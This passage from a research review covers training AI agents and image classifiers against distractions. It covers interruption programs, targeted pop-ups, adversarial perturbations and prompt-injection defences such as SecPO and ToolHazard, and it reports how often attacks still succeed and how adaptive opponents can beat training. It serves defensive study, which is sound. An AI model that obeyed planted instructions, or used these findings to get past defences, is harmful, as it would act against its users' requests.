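Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, wrote 153 small programs that interrupt the model by acting like another person using the computer, for example by opening a folder or triggering a notification. They kept 24 of them out of training and reserved them for testing. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning and, separately, using supervised training on successful attempts found by a search. They ran each method with and without interruptions. The table shows the percentage of 300 tasks that each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

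| Training | Undisturbed | New interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, no interruptions | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, with interruptions | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| Successful attempts, no interruptions | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| Successful attempts, with interruptions | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Training with interruptions made reinforcement learning less effective in both tests. In supervised training, it improved the result on new interruptions by 0.7 points, or two tasks, but lowered the result without interruptions by 1.3 points. The test left little room for improvement, because interruptions lowered the untrained model's score by only 2.4 points. The 24 test programs also came from the same library as the training programs, so they were closer to new samples from known families than to a held-out family.

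### When someone writes the distraction for the task

Ma and colleagues also tested pop-ups written with knowledge of the user's goal. In this small test of eight goals, GPT-4o followed ordinary pop-ups 5% of the time and targeted ones 33% to 40% of the time. GLM-4v followed ordinary pop-ups 60% of the time and targeted ones 58% to 71% of the time.

GLM-4v was 12 times as likely as GPT-4o to follow an ordinary pop-up, but only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to follow a targeted one. An agent's score on ordinary distractions can therefore greatly overstate how well it would resist deliberate ones.

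### Lessons from attacks on images

Image classifiers show a similar difference between random and deliberate disturbances. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) compared random fog, snow and other patterns with versions optimized to cause errors. The random versions had little effect, while the optimized ones made classifiers confidently wrong. Light snow with optimized flake intensity and direction did more harm than heavy random snow. Training on random image noise helps with some other random corruptions, but it therefore may not help against disturbances optimized to cause errors.

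Worst-case training works much better against the type of attack it uses, but only part of the benefit transfers to others. The researchers measured this with a score for each attack,

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at strength }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on that attack, at strength }k}$$

so 100 means that the classifier does as well as those trained on the attack itself. The table shows classifiers trained on attacks that change every pixel by at most a set amount, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column averages the scores for six types of attack absent from that training.

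| Largest change in training | Undisturbed accuracy (%) | Score on the trained type | Score on six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At a limit of 4, training raised the average score on the other attacks from 14.0 to 42.3, about a third of the way to 100. This is close to the 37% of the gain that transferred to misleading tool metadata, though the two experiments are very different. Raising the limit to 16 improved resistance to the trained type but reduced resistance to the others.

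Strengthening a classifier's training against one attack can make it more vulnerable to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), training on stronger image warping generally improved accuracy on strong warping but lowered accuracy on all four other types of attack.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is sometimes unavoidable. In a simplified version of their example, the correct label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and 900 weak features each equal 0.1 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier could use the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones, which averages 90 times the label and has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

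One opponent can change every feature by 0.2. This can't reverse the strong feature, but it shifts the sum by 180, enough to turn an average of +90 into −90. Another opponent can make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum. A classifier can protect against the first opponent by relying on the strong feature, or against the second by relying on the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than guessing when its performance is averaged over two such opponents.

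### The cost of training on several attacks

The choice isn't always so stark with real images, but defending against several attacks still involves a tradeoff. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using two types of attack. One made small changes to every pixel, and the other limited the total change to the image. For each test image, the opponent could use whichever attack worked.

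A classifier trained only on the first attack was right 16.4% of the time, and one trained only on the second was right 53.1% of the time. Training on the more harmful attack for each image raised accuracy to 61.1%. A classifier that matched the best single-attack classifier on each attack would reach 66.2% if its errors on the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. Across the experiments, classifiers trained on several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those trained on one.

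The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of attack types, because the trainer has to search for a harmful example of each. The search would be especially compute-intensive for agents, because testing each distraction may require a complete rollout.

Even training on every known type of distraction doesn't fully protect against combinations of them. Another classifier, trained on both small pixel changes and rotated or shifted images, scored 65.7% when the opponent had to choose one type, but 56.0% when the opponent could mix them.

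The search used in training can also make a model look safer than it is. Classifiers of handwritten digits trained on three types of attack seemed to resist all three, but other search methods lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Training had made harmful changes harder for its own search to find, but the classifiers were still vulnerable to them.

### Training agents to disregard planted instructions

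A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in a web page or tool output to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. The user's request hasn't changed, so the agent should still complete it. The planted instruction is therefore a deliberate distractor.

Developers train models on tasks that contain planted instructions, and either reward the models for completing the original request or show them examples of it being completed. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), several earlier defences used planted instructions that were written by hand or made from templates, much like the advertisements in WebShop. Companies and academic researchers now commonly use an automated system to find instructions that still fool the model and then train the model on those, which brings the training closer to the worst-case objective.

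*SecPO* (2026) shows how much the training method can matter. Meta-SecAlign, which the paper calls the best-defended model before its own, was trained on simulated attacks. The SecPO model was trained on stronger attacks found by an automated search, and learned to imitate the predicted responses of an ideal model that follows only trusted instructions. The researchers tested both models with three attack methods that adapt to the defence. The most successful method fooled Meta-SecAlign 94.0% of the time and the SecPO model 13.3% of the time.

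SecPO changed both the training examples and what the model learned from them, so the stronger examples may not explain all of the improvement. The model also resisted adaptive attacks hidden in images, which the researchers had not set out to prevent, so some of its resistance extends beyond the form of attack used in training.

*ToolHazard* (2026) directly measures transfer to new attack strategies. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on planted instructions that used three strategies, then tested it on instructions that used three other strategies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

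| Strategies in training | Success of the three test strategies (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2 |
| Three others | 26.9 |
| All six | 25.5 |

Training on the other strategies produced 87% of the reduction achieved by training on all six. This is a much larger share than for misleading metadata, perhaps because the strategies present the same kinds of planted instruction in different ways. But a quarter of the attacks succeeded even after the model had trained on every strategy. These attacks came from a fixed list, so an opponent who adapts could succeed more often.

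A more general approach is to teach the model which text comes from the user. Ma and colleagues marked the user's goal with a special token and trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow only the marked text, using examples of ordinary written requests rather than screens. The model then followed misleading chat messages 53.6% of the time, down from 61.8%. For pop-ups, where an agent must not only recognize the user's request but also know which button closes the window, the rate rose slightly, from 54.3% to 55.7%.

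### What random training leaves to an opponent

Training with random distractions can make an agent less likely to fail in ordinary clutter. It can also make harmful distractions rarer within the types it covers, but it can't ensure that none remain. If a share $f$ of possible distractions still works, an opponent who tries $n$ of them independently at random will find at least one that works with probability $1-(1-f)^n$.

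| Share that still works | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the share tenfold is valuable if each attempt is expensive or likely to be noticed. It is much less valuable if the opponent can practise privately on a copy of the agent. An opponent who learns from each failure would also need fewer attempts than the table suggests, and could switch to a family of distractions that training left out.

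Random training could even help such an opponent. In the model with one real signal and two spurious cues, randomizing one cue made the model rely more on the other. Its average accuracy across reversals of each cue hardly changed, but an opponent who chose which cue to reverse could now reduce accuracy to 50%, compared with 72% without the randomization. Randomizing both cues prevents this, but the trainer has to know about both.
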